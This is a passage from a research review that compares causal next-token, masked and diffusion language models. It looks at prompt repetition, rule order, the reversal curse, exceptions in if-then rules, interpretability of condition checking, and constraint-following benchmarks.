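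The model with the two-way mask did much worse than the causal model in Morgunov and Batista's tests, though they describe the result as "no overall benefit." When the prompt gave only a target molecule, the causal model had the reference plan among its top ten answers 42.5% of the time, and the two-way model 29.4%. When the prompt also gave a required starting material, the causal model did so 37.5% of the time and the two-way model 18.1%. Most of the difference came from choosing the plan's first reaction. When that reaction was right, the two models completed the rest of the plan about equally often.

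This result may not apply to ordinary instructions. The model has only 15.8 million parameters, the test has only 160 molecules, and the prompts use a rigid notation with labelled fields. A causal model can learn what each field means from its label, so looking ahead may add little, though that doesn't explain why it made the plans worse.

### Repeating the prompt

Repeating an instruction in the prompt is one way to test the effect of reading direction without training anything. If "Refund the order unless it is flagged" appears twice, the second "refund" comes after the first "flagged", so its hidden state can reflect the exception even under a causal mask.

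Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested the effect of repeating the whole prompt on seven commercial models from early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the models answered without reasoning first, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and never significantly reduced it. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help, so the benefit came from the repeated words.

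The pattern fits the causal-mask explanation. For multiple-choice questions, repetition helped more when the answer options came before the question. In that order, a causal model processes the options without access to the question, much as it processes "Refund the order" without access to the exception. In a test that required the 25th name in a list of 50, repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97%.

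But repetition probably helps in other ways besides making up for the mask. Three copies often worked much better than two on the list tasks, even though two are enough to give every word access to every other. A second copy also puts the important words closer to the answer. *PARTREP* (2026) may help to separate these effects. It repeats only the words that the model found hardest to predict, and keeps most of the benefit of repeating everything. Researchers could use the same approach to repeat only the command, only the exception or both.

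When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, repeating the prompt significantly improved results in only five of 28 combinations and significantly worsened them in one. They point out that a model's reasoning often starts by restating the request. The restated words come after the whole prompt, so their hidden states can reflect all of it. The causal mask may therefore matter little for models that reason before they answer.

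These tests didn't vary the position of an exception. An experiment could use four versions of each instruction, with the exception first or last and the whole prompt given once or twice. If the causal mask is responsible for errors, models should make more when the exception comes last, and repetition should help mainly in that case. Running the same instructions on Zhang and colleagues' models would show whether reading the prompt in both directions has the same effect as repeating it.

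### The order of if-then rules

Models can also be sensitive to the order of statements when that order makes no logical difference. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) gave models some facts and invented rules, such as "If fum, then wozz", and asked for a step-by-step proof. They listed the same rules in different orders. The table shows how often the proof was entirely correct when it needed 12 rules.

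| Order of the rules | GPT-4-turbo | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the proof | 96.5% | 88.0% |
| Mostly the same | 76.0% | 74.5% |
| Unrelated | 82.0% | 65.5% |
| Mostly reversed | 84.5% | 59.5% |
| Fully reversed | 84.0% | 57.5% |

Both models did best when they could use the rules in the order they read them. Chen and colleagues suggest that either next-token prediction or habits learned from the training text could be responsible.

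The mask alone can't easily explain GPT-4-turbo's results. In the fully reversed order, each rule comes before the one that establishes its condition, which should be hardest for a model that can't look ahead. Yet GPT-4-turbo did better with this order than with one close to the proof's. Order also mattered even though the models wrote out their reasoning, which made repeating the prompt nearly useless in Leviathan and colleagues' tests.

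The errors suggest another cause. Models tended to apply the rules in the order listed, and when the next rule's condition wasn't yet established, they often invented a fact to satisfy it. For PaLM 2-L, invented facts made 8.5% of proofs wrong when the rules were in the best order and 30.0% when they were reversed. A model could make this error even if its hidden states represented every rule correctly. Repeating the rules would be an easy way to check this, because it gives a causal model access to later rules without changing their order.

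Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in school mathematics problems, where reordering the sentences reduced GPT-4-turbo's accuracy from 94.1% to 85.0%. That drop probably overstates the typical effect, because they looked for orders that made a model fail. All these models are now old, and the size of the effect could be quite different in current ones.

### Facts learned in one direction

So far the instruction has been in the prompt, where every later token can attend to all of it. Reading direction can matter more for what a model stores in its parameters during training. Chen and colleagues mention the best-known case, the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. A model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A".

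If a shop trains a model on the sentence "Flagged orders go to Dana", next-token training teaches the model to predict "Dana" from "Flagged orders go to", but not "Flagged" from "Dana". The model may therefore answer "Who handles flagged orders?" correctly and fail on "What does Dana handle?". Both questions would be easy if the sentence were in the prompt, because the model would generate its answer with both "Flagged" and "Dana" already in context.

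Here the loss matters more than the attention mask. A prefix language model reads its prompt in both directions, but its loss only trains it to predict later words from earlier ones, so it could have the same weakness. Masked prediction and span corruption do train a model to predict "Flagged" when "Dana" is visible. Diffusion does too, but only for half of the loss weight on "Flagged". These objectives should therefore make it easier to retrieve a fact in either direction.

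Nie and colleagues report that LLaDA, their diffusion model, outperformed GPT-4o at completing poems in reverse. One would expect this from their losses, but the two models differ in so many other ways that the comparison can't establish the cause. Samuel and Charpentier's design would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could add several hundred invented facts to the training text, each stated in one direction only, and train models with different weights on the two losses. They could then ask about each fact in both directions, using a causal mask for every model. If accuracy on the reversed questions rose with the weight on diffusion, the loss would be responsible, because all the models would read the questions the same way.

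## Are if-then rules and exceptions handled differently?

A model following "If the manager approves, refund the order, otherwise decline" has to work out whether the manager approved and then choose the matching action. Specifications are usually harder to follow, because the result of one rule can be the condition of the next and an exception can cancel a rule that would otherwise apply. Researchers have compared masked, encoder-decoder and next-token models on chains of simple rules, but no published study seems to have compared them on exceptions.

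### Chains of rules in three kinds of model

Roy, M and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, gave models a few facts and rules and asked whether a claim followed. In one example, Batman is kind and generous, anyone kind and generous is helpful, and anyone helpful is friendly. It takes two rules to reach "Batman is friendly", so the example has a depth of 2. The rules contain no negations or exceptions. (The paper calls this causal reasoning, but the task is ordinary deduction.)

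Roy and colleagues trained four models further on 40,000 examples, with 5,000 at each depth from 0 to 7. They then tested the models on 3,600 new examples with depths from 0 to 11, so a third of the test needed longer chains than any in training. A second test set of the same size replaced the ordinary words with random strings such as "a#d}", so a model couldn't reach the answer by associating "generous" with "helpful".

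| Model | Type | Parameters | Accuracy, ordinary words | Accuracy, random strings | AUC, ordinary words | AUC, random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-base | encoder-decoder | 250M | 76% | 54% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| BART-base | encoder-decoder | 139M | 74% | 55% | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | next-token | 1.7B | 73% | 53% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| BERT-base | masked | 110M | 71% | 61% | 0.76 | 0.60 |

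(The AUC is the probability that a model gives a random true claim a higher score than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

These results support the paper's title only weakly. On ordinary words, the four accuracies are within five points of each other, and the next-token model did slightly better than BERT. The best evidence for the title is BERT's lead on random strings, where it stayed above chance up to about depth 7, compared with depth 3 for Qwen3. But Flan-T5 and BART also have encoders and did barely better than Qwen3 on this test, so reading the rules in both directions can't be enough to explain BERT's lead. The models also have different tokenizers, which may split a string like "a#d}" in ways that make the task easier or harder.

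BERT's advantage is clearer in the AUC on ordinary words, but the AUC is hard to reconcile with the accuracies. About half of the claims are true, so a model that judges 73% of them correctly would normally have an AUC of about 0.73, even if the AUC were computed from its yes-or-no answers alone. Qwen3's AUC of 0.50 suggests that Roy and colleagues ranked the claims by a score that had little relation to its answers.

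BERT wasn't consistently better on long chains either. With ordinary words, its accuracy fell from 79.7% at depth 6 to 53.3% at depths 10 and 11, where BART still scored about 60% (calculated from the paper's other scores). Roy and colleagues also examined how the path of the hidden states curves from one reasoning step to the next. Between depths 6 and 11, this curvature stayed most stable in BERT and changed most in Qwen3. They interpret BERT's stability as a sign that it applies a consistent internal procedure, but its accuracy fell almost to chance over the same depths, so stable curvature evidently doesn't mean that the model is reasoning correctly.

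Even a clear win for BERT would have been hard to interpret. Qwen3 has 15 times as many parameters as BERT, is about seven years newer and was trained on different text. Qwen3 and Flan-T5 had also already been instruction-tuned, unlike BERT and BART. Roy and colleagues used the same learning rate for all four models, which may have suited some better than others.

Differences within a family can be much larger than those in the table. In *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models*, Pirozelli et al. (2023) trained BERT-large and RoBERTa-large on the logic test LogicNLI. BERT-large scored 42.5% and RoBERTa-large 72.7%, although both are masked models of similar size. BERT-base scored 92.3% on SimpleLogic and 71% on the deeper version that Roy and colleagues adapted from it. Roy and colleagues also cite *Enhancing Transformers for Generalizable First-Order Logical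 Entailment* (Zheng et al., 2025), which they say found comparable performance in encoder-based and decoder-only models.

Next-token training doesn't prevent a model from solving these chains. GPT-5, which is a next-token model as far as is publicly known, scored 100% on both test sets without any training on the task. It reasoned before answering, so it could write down each intermediate conclusion and use it in the next step. Roy and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 took about 91 hours to do what BERT did in ten minutes. But Claude Opus 4.1, another reasoning model, scored only 65% on random strings, compared with 93% on ordinary words.

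If BERT does have an advantage on unfamiliar words, the cause could be its attention mask rather than its loss. Ewer and colleagues found that a fully visible mask helped their next-token models handle inputs longer than those in training. Training both models in an Ettin pair on Roy and colleagues' examples would show whether the combination of mask and loss matters for chains of rules.

### Checking the condition and choosing the answer

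Accuracy doesn't show how a model applies a rule. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) looked for separate steps inside three next-token models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B). Their main prompt gave the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight solved examples and a new number.

The condition and the answer normally change together, which makes it difficult to tell which one a hidden state encodes. If copying a hidden state from a prompt with the number 2 into a prompt with the number 7 changes "dog" to "cat", the state could encode either "the condition is false" or "the answer is cat". Thavarasa and Sukumar separated the two by also swapping the animals in the rule, so that numbers above 5 gave "cat".

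This gives four prompts. The base prompt has the usual rule and a number such as 7, and its answer is "dog". The researchers copied the last token's hidden state from each of the other three prompts into the model's run on the base prompt, one layer at a time. The table shows what the model should then output under each explanation.

| State copied from | Condition there | Answer there | Result if the state carries the condition | Result if the state carries the answer |
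|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rule, number 2 | false | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule, number 7 | true | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule, number 2 | false | dog | cat | dog |

The last two rows distinguish the explanations. In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, states from layers 20 to 22 behaved as if they carried the condition. Copying them from the swapped rule with the number 7 left "dog" in place every time, while copying them from the swapped rule with the number 2 produced "cat" in 97% to 100% of cases. By layer 23 the state carried the answer, since copying it produced "cat" in 99% of cases with the number 7 and in none with the number 2.

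Thavarasa and Sukumar repeated this in six languages, for 18 combinations of model and language. In 17 of them, a middle layer met the strict criterion they had set in advance for carrying the condition. The exception was Qwen3-8B in Tamil, which missed the 60% threshold by three points at the layer their procedure picked but passed at a slightly earlier layer.

Copying the hidden state at the number had its largest effect around layers 14 and 15, and had no effect by layer 20. The model seems to check the condition at the number and then move the result to the last token, much as it moves information about "not" to the word it negates. The causal mask partly forces this route, because the rule comes before the number and its tokens can't attend to later ones. A model with a fully visible mask could mark the right animal within the rule.

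The four prompts can't exclude one rival explanation, that the middle layers carry the number rather than the result of checking it. Thavarasa and Sukumar think this unlikely, because the number's own position has stopped mattering by then, but they note that copying a state between rules with different thresholds would settle the question. For example, a researcher could copy the state for the number 6 under "greater than 5" into a prompt with the number 3 under "greater than 7". The model should then answer "dog" if the state carries "true", but still answer "cat" if it carries "6", because 6 isn't greater than 7.

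The evidence that the same layers handle other conditions is weaker. The researchers tried thresholds of 3 and 7, membership of a set of numbers, and whether a letter is a vowel. But for these they compared only true and false conditions under the usual rule, so the effects could come from either the condition or the answer. For two of the thresholds, the layer with the largest effect was 27 or 29, where Gemma-3-4B's state carried the answer in the main experiment. A version with three outputs used the swapped prompts and reproduced the main result.

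Thavarasa and Sukumar then looked for the step that turns "true" or "false" into a particular word. In each model, they trained a small set of directions in the hidden state so that copying them between prompts would swap "dog" and "cat". The swap worked on every new prompt they tested with those two words. When the rule used "fox" and "owl" instead, the same directions changed the answer in at most 1.3% of cases. In Gemma-3-4B, however, they worked at least 97% of the time when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese, with the answers still "dog" and "cat".

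So the directions seem to be tied to the two words rather than to a general instruction such as "take the other branch". Directions trained on two pairs at once worked for both "dog" and "cat" and "block" and "allow", but still failed on "fox" and "owl". This is expected in the layers examined, where the state already carries the answer word. A general step could exist earlier in the network or at other words in the prompt. It might also have no direction of its own, if the model uses the condition to select which word to copy from the rule.

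These results matter for checking and steering how a model follows a rule. If the middle layers carry the condition separately, a probe there could show, before the model acts, whether it represents the manager as having approved the refund. If the model then issued a wrong refund, the probe would show whether it had represented the approval incorrectly, or correctly but issued the refund anyway. Steering the model's representation of the condition should work even if the rule's actions are worded differently, whereas a direction that turns "answer" into "refuse" might stop working if someone rewrote the rule to say "decline".

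That is still a prediction for realistic rules. Thavarasa and Sukumar replaced the animals with "block" and "allow", or "flag" and "approve", and Gemma-3-4B showed the same pattern, but the condition was still about a number. In a realistic rule, a manager's approval may be described over several sentences, and a refund is an action rather than a single word. They also analysed only cases where the model answered all four prompts correctly, so the experiment doesn't show what goes wrong when a model breaks a rule.

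Thavarasa and Sukumar studied only next-token models, but their four prompts would also work on a masked or diffusion model if a mask symbol were added after the last "Output:". Suppose two prompts differ only in the number. If copying LLaDA's states at the words of the rule from one prompt to the other changed the answer, then LLaDA would be passing information about the number through those words, which is impossible in Gemma and Qwen3.

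### Rules that contradict habit

A model can give the right answer without using the rule in its prompt if the rule describes something it already learned in training. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, tested this with short programs in a simplified version of C. The prompt gave formal rules for what each symbol does, and the model had to predict the variables' final values.

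In one version, the rules swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that "+" meant subtract and "<" meant greater than. In another, unfamiliar symbols from an ancient Caucasian script replaced the usual ones. The table shows accuracy on 162 human-written programs. The Llama model was prompted to reason step by step, which the other models do by default.

| Model | No rules given | Usual meanings | Exchanged meanings | New symbols |
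|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 75% | 75% | 3% | 56% |
| o3-mini | 94% | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| QwQ-32B | 93% | 98% | 71% | 82% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 100% | 97% | 94% |

The models barely needed the rules when the symbols had their usual meanings. When the meanings changed, Llama almost always failed, even though it could predict more than half of the programs with symbols it had probably rarely seen. Those unfamiliar symbols also used more tokens, which should have made that version harder. Llama therefore seems to have failed because it treated "+" as addition, not because it could not apply the rules. Similarly, models still predict "frog" after "not an amphibian". In both cases, a strong association from training conflicts with what the prompt specifies.

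A next-token model can overcome such a habit on short programs, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did. It was much less reliable on long, computer-generated programs, where its accuracy fell from 69% with the usual meanings to 26% with the exchanged ones. Some scores also depended heavily on how the researchers wrote the rules. QwQ-32B's score fell from 71% to 7% when they wrote the same exchanged meanings in a more detailed notation.

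The models in this test date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well do better. None were masked or diffusion models, though those could learn the same habit from the same code.

### Exceptions and priorities among many rules

In a long specification, a model also has to find the rules that apply. *RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this, starting with 200 simple if-then rules taken from government reports, how-to guides, contracts and book summaries. Language models rewrote each rule in five rounds, adding conditions and reversing meanings. In some versions, they finished by adding an exception, a conflicting rule or a requirement that nothing can override. The average rule grew from 18 words to 71.

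Each of the 96 questions describes a situation in about 750 words and depends on five rules, which the model has to find among 200. Another language model grades the answer from 0 to 100, with no partial credit for any item on the marking scheme. Yu and colleagues tested 11 models from 2026. They switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could and set it to low for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 53.8, when all five rules came from the same source, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 50.3, when they came from different sources. Rules with exceptions were the hardest type. Models applied them correctly 34.6% of the time, compared with 42.7% for rules with conflicts. Of the seven question types, questions about which rule takes priority had the lowest average score, at 28.4.

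The 34.6% includes rules that a model never mentioned. On average, the models cited only about 59% of the relevant rules, so many of the failures with exceptions may come from overlooking the rule rather than misreading "except". But even among the answers that cited all five relevant rules, 57.0% handled an exception or a conflict incorrectly. MiniMax-M2.7 scored 25.4 when it had to find the five relevant rules among 200, and only 40.5 when it received just those five.

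The number of steps mattered more than anything else that Yu and colleagues measured about the questions. The average score was 68.1 when the longest chain of reasoning had two steps, 40.0 when it had three and 31.2 when it had four. This fits the results from Roy and colleagues' simpler rules, where accuracy also fell with depth in all four trained models. Since models use written reasoning to keep track of such steps, switching it off probably lowered the scores considerably. (The automatic grades agreed fairly well with human ones, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.84 for the five models checked.)

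### Nested exceptions

An exception can have exceptions of its own. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models on an invented law about who may crew a spacecraft. Applicants need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt in every case. If $L$ means having the hours and the licence, $S$ being 60 or over, $O$ an orbital mission and $V$ having 1,000 hours, an applicant meets this requirement when

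$$L \lor (S \land \lnot O) \lor V$$

The symbols $\lor$, $\land$ and $\lnot$ stand for "or", "and" and "not".

All three researchers work for Aethis, which sells an alternative to using language models for such decisions, and their paper compares the models with the company's own software. We can learn little from the software's 100% score, because it ran the same formal rules that defined the correct answers, while the language models had to read the law. The models' scores are still useful, particularly since the researchers published the test and reported results that weakened their own case.

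In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right. It rejected a 59-year-old with 1,000 flight hours and no licence, apparently treating the exemption for experienced pilots as if it depended on age. The researchers reran each of its seven failures ten times, and it was wrong all 70 times. A prompt that told the model to consider each exemption separately reduced the wrongful rejections from seven to four but led to 20 wrongful approvals.

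Most of these failures had disappeared by April. Claude Opus 4.6, tested under the same name and with the same prompts, got 67 of the 68 cases right. GPT-5.4 had already got all 68 right in March. On a separate test about building insurance, it first scored 56 out of 58, then 74 out of 74 on an enlarged set. Simpson and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim about how the amount of reasoning affects GPT-5.4 because they couldn't reproduce it. They then wrote 20 harder insurance cases, and four versions of leading models each got between 18 and 20 right.

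Current next-token models can therefore handle nested exceptions, at least when the law is short and the facts come as a neat list. The much lower scores on RuleWeaver are probably due to the other things its questions require, such as finding the rules, extracting the facts from a story and carrying conclusions from one step to the next.

It is unknown whether another objective would make exceptions easier to learn, and anyone testing this would have to choose the cases carefully. The four conditions in the spacecraft law can be true or false in 16 combinations. A model that ignored "unless the mission is orbital" would be wrong in only one of them, where the applicant is over 60, the mission is orbital and neither of the other two routes applies. That model would still score 94% if every combination were equally common.

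A researcher could train both models in each Ettin pair on many invented laws of this form and score them only on the combinations where an exception decides the answer. Each law should appear in two versions, with the exception before or after the rule it modifies, because a causal mask keeps a later "unless" out of the hidden states of the words before it. If the models pretrained with masked language modeling did better only when the exception came last, the causal mask would be the likely reason. An equal lead in both versions would suggest that the advantage came from something they learned in pretraining instead.

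## Do diffusion models keep constraints on their output better?

The main reason to expect diffusion models to keep constraints better is that they read the whole answer in both directions while writing it, and they can write around required words at any position. Suppose a shop requires every refund email to end with a certain legal sentence. With a masked diffusion model, the shop's program can put that sentence at the end of the blank answer and never mask it, so the model can use it as context when filling in the rest. A next-token model has to write the rest of the email before the sentence is in place.

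Diffusion models might keep constraints less well, mainly because they usually fill in several words per step and choose each one independently, which can break a constraint that links two words.

### Filling two gaps in one step

Suppose the email contains "Your refund is …, so we will … it", and the model considers three completions possible.

| First gap | Second gap | Probability |
|---|---|---|
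| approved | send | 30% |
| approved | issue | 30% |
| declined | withhold | 40% |

The most likely word for the first gap is "approved", at 60%, and the most likely word for the second, considered separately, is "withhold", at 40%. A model that fills both gaps in one step with its top choices therefore produces "Your refund is approved, so we will withhold it", a sentence it gives zero probability. Sampling the two words independently instead gives a consistent pair only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Filling one gap at a time avoids the error because the probability of "withhold" drops to zero once "approved" is in place.

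Cheng, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *SDAR*, reduce such errors by filling a gap only when its top word has a probability above some threshold $\tau$. If no gap qualifies, the model fills the one it is most confident about. When $k$ words each have a probability of at least $\tau$, the probability of all of them together is at least

$$1 - k(1-\tau)$$

With a threshold of 0.9, two words chosen in the same step have a joint probability of at least 80%, but with ten words the guaranteed minimum is zero. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, scores rose consistently as the threshold approached 1.

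In *Diffusion Language Models*, Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) gave LLaDA and Dream room for 1,024 tokens and varied the number of steps. Both models did badly at mathematics and programming when they filled many tokens per step, and improved steadily with more steps. Fewer steps also mean less computation, so choosing tokens independently within a step may not be the only cause of the poor results.

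Writing one token per step is safer but takes much more computation. In the same study, Dream used about 1,200 times as much computation as the next-token model Qwen3-8B to answer school mathematics questions. Speed is also much of the appeal of diffusion models. In *DiffusionGemma*, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag introduce Google's open diffusion model of that name, which they say is up to four times faster than ordinary models because it writes whole blocks of text at once.

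### Constraints inside the answer

*In-Place Instruction Following in Diffusion Language Models* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the developers of LLaDA) tests how well diffusion models use a constraint in the middle of their own answer. In each of the 5,037 examples in its test, IIF-Bench, a program puts a constraint into the blank answer, and the model fills in the text before and after it.

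The constraints come in three kinds. A literal constraint requires the continuation to contain a given sentence or set of phrases word for word. A style constraint requires one of 12 styles, such as "joyful pastoral", and a discourse constraint requires one of eight moves in an argument, such as a counterexample or rebuttal. The model can't alter the constraint, but it can still violate it in the text that follows.

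GPT-5 graded each answer out of 100, with 40 points for following the constraint and 60 for coherence and how well the answer met the user's request. The next-token models received the same constraints in words, along with the position where each should apply.

| Model | Type | Literal | Style | Discourse | Overall | Overall after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | next-token | 63.7 | 67.2 | 70.4 | 67.1 | – |
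| Qwen3-8B | next-token | 61.4 | 65.8 | 67.6 | 64.9 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | next-token | 58.7 | 62.4 | 65.2 | 62.1 | – |
| LLaDA-1.5 | diffusion | 67.4 | 64.5 | 56.6 | 62.8 | 74.2 |
| LLaDA-8B | diffusion | 62.2 | 58.9 | 51.4 | 57.5 | 75.0 |
| MMaDA | diffusion | 60.3 | 56.1 | 50.2 | 55.5 | 70.9 |
| Dream-7B | diffusion | 59.8 | 56.9 | 48.7 | 55.1 | 72.3 |

Before any special training, the diffusion models averaged 57.75, lower than any of the next-token models. They were about level with the next-token models on literal constraints, which require reproducing exact words, but 16 points behind on discourse constraints. Having the constraint in place from the start evidently doesn't ensure that a model will follow it.

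Nie, Li and colleagues then trained the diffusion models further with a method called GRAFT. In the first stage, the models learned to restore masked text around a constraint, with no loss on the constraint. In the second, they learned to prefer answers that met the constraint over versions of the same answers that didn't. GRAFT raised the average by 15.35 points to 73.10, and the first stage alone accounted for 11.3 points of that gain.

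The tuned diffusion models beat all three next-token models on literal and style constraints, while GPT-4o still did slightly better on discourse constraints. The next-token models had no comparable training, so these results don't establish an advantage for diffusion. Tuning Qwen3-8B on the same examples, with the constraints stated in words, would make the comparison much fairer.

The gains also shrank when an answer contained more than one constraint, as most specifications do. Tuned LLaDA-8B fell from 75.0 with one constraint to 67.1 with three, and from 69.6 to 58.4 on discourse constraints. GRAFT trained the models on only one constraint at a time, so training on examples with several might recover some of the loss.

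### Turning up attention to the constraint

An untuned model might fail because it can't write a rebuttal, or because it gives too little weight to the request for one. Nie, Li and colleagues tried to tell these apart by increasing attention to the constraint while the model wrote, without changing any parameters. If $S$ is the set of constraint tokens, the attention that token $i$ gives to the others becomes

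$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{Q_i K_j^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + M_{ij} + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[j \in S]\right)$$

The fraction is the model's usual attention score, $M_{ij}$ is the attention mask, and $\alpha$ is the extra weight. The softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. If the constraint normally gets 10% of a token's attention, setting $\alpha$ to 1 raises its share to about 23%.

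A moderate increase in the attention scores made both LLaDA and Dream follow the constraints better, while a large one made the text less fluent and less suited to its context. Nie, Li and colleagues conclude that the models often fail because they give the constraint too low a priority, not simply because they lack the ability to meet it. The improvement supports this, since adding a number to the attention scores can't teach a model to write a rebuttal. But it doesn't show how much of the failure comes from low priority, and some constraints may still be too hard for the models.

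This problem also may not be specific to diffusion. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, blocking late attention made next-token models more accurate on negated prompts, so those models also had some ability they didn't normally use. Applying the same extra attention to a constraint in Qwen3-8B's prompt would test whether next-token models under-weight constraints too.

### General instruction-following scores

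IFEval is a common test of instruction following. It has about 540 prompts whose requirements a program can check, such as a minimum length or a required keyword. The table gives scores for diffusion models and for next-token models of similar size.

| Model | How it writes | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | diffusion | 59.9 |
| Dream-7B | diffusion | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | next-token | 75.3 |
| SDAR-8B | diffusion in blocks of 4 tokens | 61.4 |
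| Next-token twin of SDAR-8B | next-token | 60.8 |
| Nemotron-LD-3B | diffusion | 68.0 |
| Nemotron-LD-3B, same parameters | next-token | 68.8 |

Dream started from the weights of the Qwen2.5 base model, but its instruction-tuned version scores 12 points lower than Qwen2.5's. The diffusion training or the differences in instruction tuning could explain the gap.

Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights*, provide good evidence that much of the gap comes from the tuning. They took the change that instruction tuning had made to Qwen2.5's parameters and blended it with the change that Dream's own tuning had made. Dream's IFEval score rose from 63.0 to 72.8 without any further training. The new score is probably slightly too high, because they used IFEval itself to choose the proportions of the blend. But the same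 blend raised Dream's score on a mathematics test from 38.4 to 45.0.

Qwen2.5's instruction tuning used a causal mask and a next-token loss, but the resulting parameter changes were still useful in Dream after its long training as a diffusion model. Dream must therefore have kept many of the internal features that the tuning depends on. This fits Goel and colleagues' finding that the two models' layers are similar.

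Nie and colleagues, who developed iLLaDA, also attribute much of its deficit to later training. They did not report an IFEval score, but they compared iLLaDA with Qwen2.5 on five tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming before and after instruction tuning. On average, iLLaDA trailed by 1.9 points before tuning and by 13.3 afterwards. Unlike iLLaDA, Qwen2.5 also had reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. When discussing the results, Nie and colleagues say that this difference "largely" explains the remaining gap, but in their conclusion they say only that it may partly explain it.

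The more cautious version seems right, because the two models' instruction data also differed. Results on IIF-Bench provide some indirect support. LLaDA-1.5, which is LLaDA with additional preference training, scored 5.4 points higher than LLaDA before GRAFT.

Cheng and colleagues removed most of these differences. They started from the same Qwen3 models, gave each version 50 billion tokens of further pretraining and 4 billion of instruction tuning, and changed only whether it trained on next-token prediction or on diffusion within short blocks. On IFEval, the diffusion version's score minus the next-token version's was 0.1, −1.8, 0.6 and 2.9 points at the four model sizes. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the largest diffusion model's 2.9-point lead may reflect better alignment, but a lead that size on 540 prompts could easily be chance.

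This experiment shows that a model can switch to diffusion without getting worse at following instructions. It hardly tests the benefits of seeing the whole answer, because the models wrote in blocks of four tokens and could look at most three tokens ahead. Similarly, Nemotron-LD scored almost the same with the same parameters whether it wrote by diffusion or from left to right.

### Two models trained from scratch

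The models that Cheng and colleagues converted had all been pretrained on next-token prediction. Their paper also describes two 2-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on the same trillion tokens, one on next-token prediction and the other on masked diffusion. Each was trained for another 100 billion tokens in two versions, one that kept the original objective and one that switched to diffusion in blocks of 16. All four versions were then instruction-tuned on the same data.

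| Pretraining, then last stage | MATH | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token, then next-token | 29.9 | 61.8 | 42.1 | 44.4 | 48.7 |
| Next-token, then blocks | 26.8 | 59.4 | 40.0 | 42.9 | 50.9 |
| Diffusion, then diffusion | 12.6 | 57.9 | 21.3 | 27.2 | 47.0 |
| Diffusion, then blocks | 23.3 | 64.7 | 39.0 | 33.5 | 47.5 |

The model that used full diffusion throughout was far behind in programming (HumanEval and MBPP) and on the harder mathematics test, but almost level on general knowledge (MMLU). Switching to blocks for the last stage nearly doubled its scores on MATH and HumanEval. A large part of its weakness therefore came from the last stages of training or from how it wrote its answers, rather than from a lack of knowledge after the first trillion tokens.

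None of these scores isolates constraints on the output, but the two models could be used to test them directly. Researchers could ask both models for refund emails that end with a given sentence. The diffusion model would write each email twice, once with the requirement stated only in the prompt and once with the sentence already placed at the end of the output. The difference between those two versions would measure the benefit of fixing text in advance. Comparing the two models when both have only the prompt would measure the combined effect of the objective, mask and generation method. The diffusion model should fill in one token per step, because tokens chosen at the same time can clash and distort the result.

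### Enforcing a format during writing

Some constraints are formal enough for a program to enforce while the model writes. For instance, a shop's software may need each decision in JSON, a standard data format, following a schema that lists the required fields. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) compares three ways to enforce such constraints.

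For next-token models, a tool such as Guidance checks every possible next token and removes those that would make a valid output impossible. DINGO does much the same for masked diffusion models, where the gaps can be in any position.

Kim and colleagues' own method, Diffinity, is for continuous diffusion models, which gradually remove noise from vectors and turn them into words only at the end. At each step, Diffinity calculates the probability that words drawn independently from the current predictions would satisfy the rule, then adjusts the vectors slightly to increase that probability. In the refund example above, the probability would be 52% if the rule allowed only the three consistent sentences.

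To calculate the probability for a long text, Diffinity represents the rule as a set of states, such as "inside a field name" or "finished". For each position $k$, a matrix $M_k$ holds the probability of moving from each state to each other state. Starting from a vector $p_0$ that puts all the probability on the initial state, the probabilities after $L$ tokens are

$$p_L = p_0 M_1 M_2 \cdots M_L$$

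The probability of satisfying the rule is the total that $p_L$ gives to the states that count as valid endings.

Kim and colleagues tested the methods on 70 JSON schemas and on 110 simple patterns of words, such as a sentence whose second word is "cat". Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the fluency of the valid sentences from 0 to 100.

| Model and method | JSON schemas satisfied | Word patterns satisfied | Fluency on word patterns |
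|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large with Guidance | 77.0% | 20.5% | 37.2 |
| LLaDA with DINGO | 63.3% | nearly 100% | about 4 |
| PLAID with Diffinity | 68.4% | 92.9% | 35.8 |

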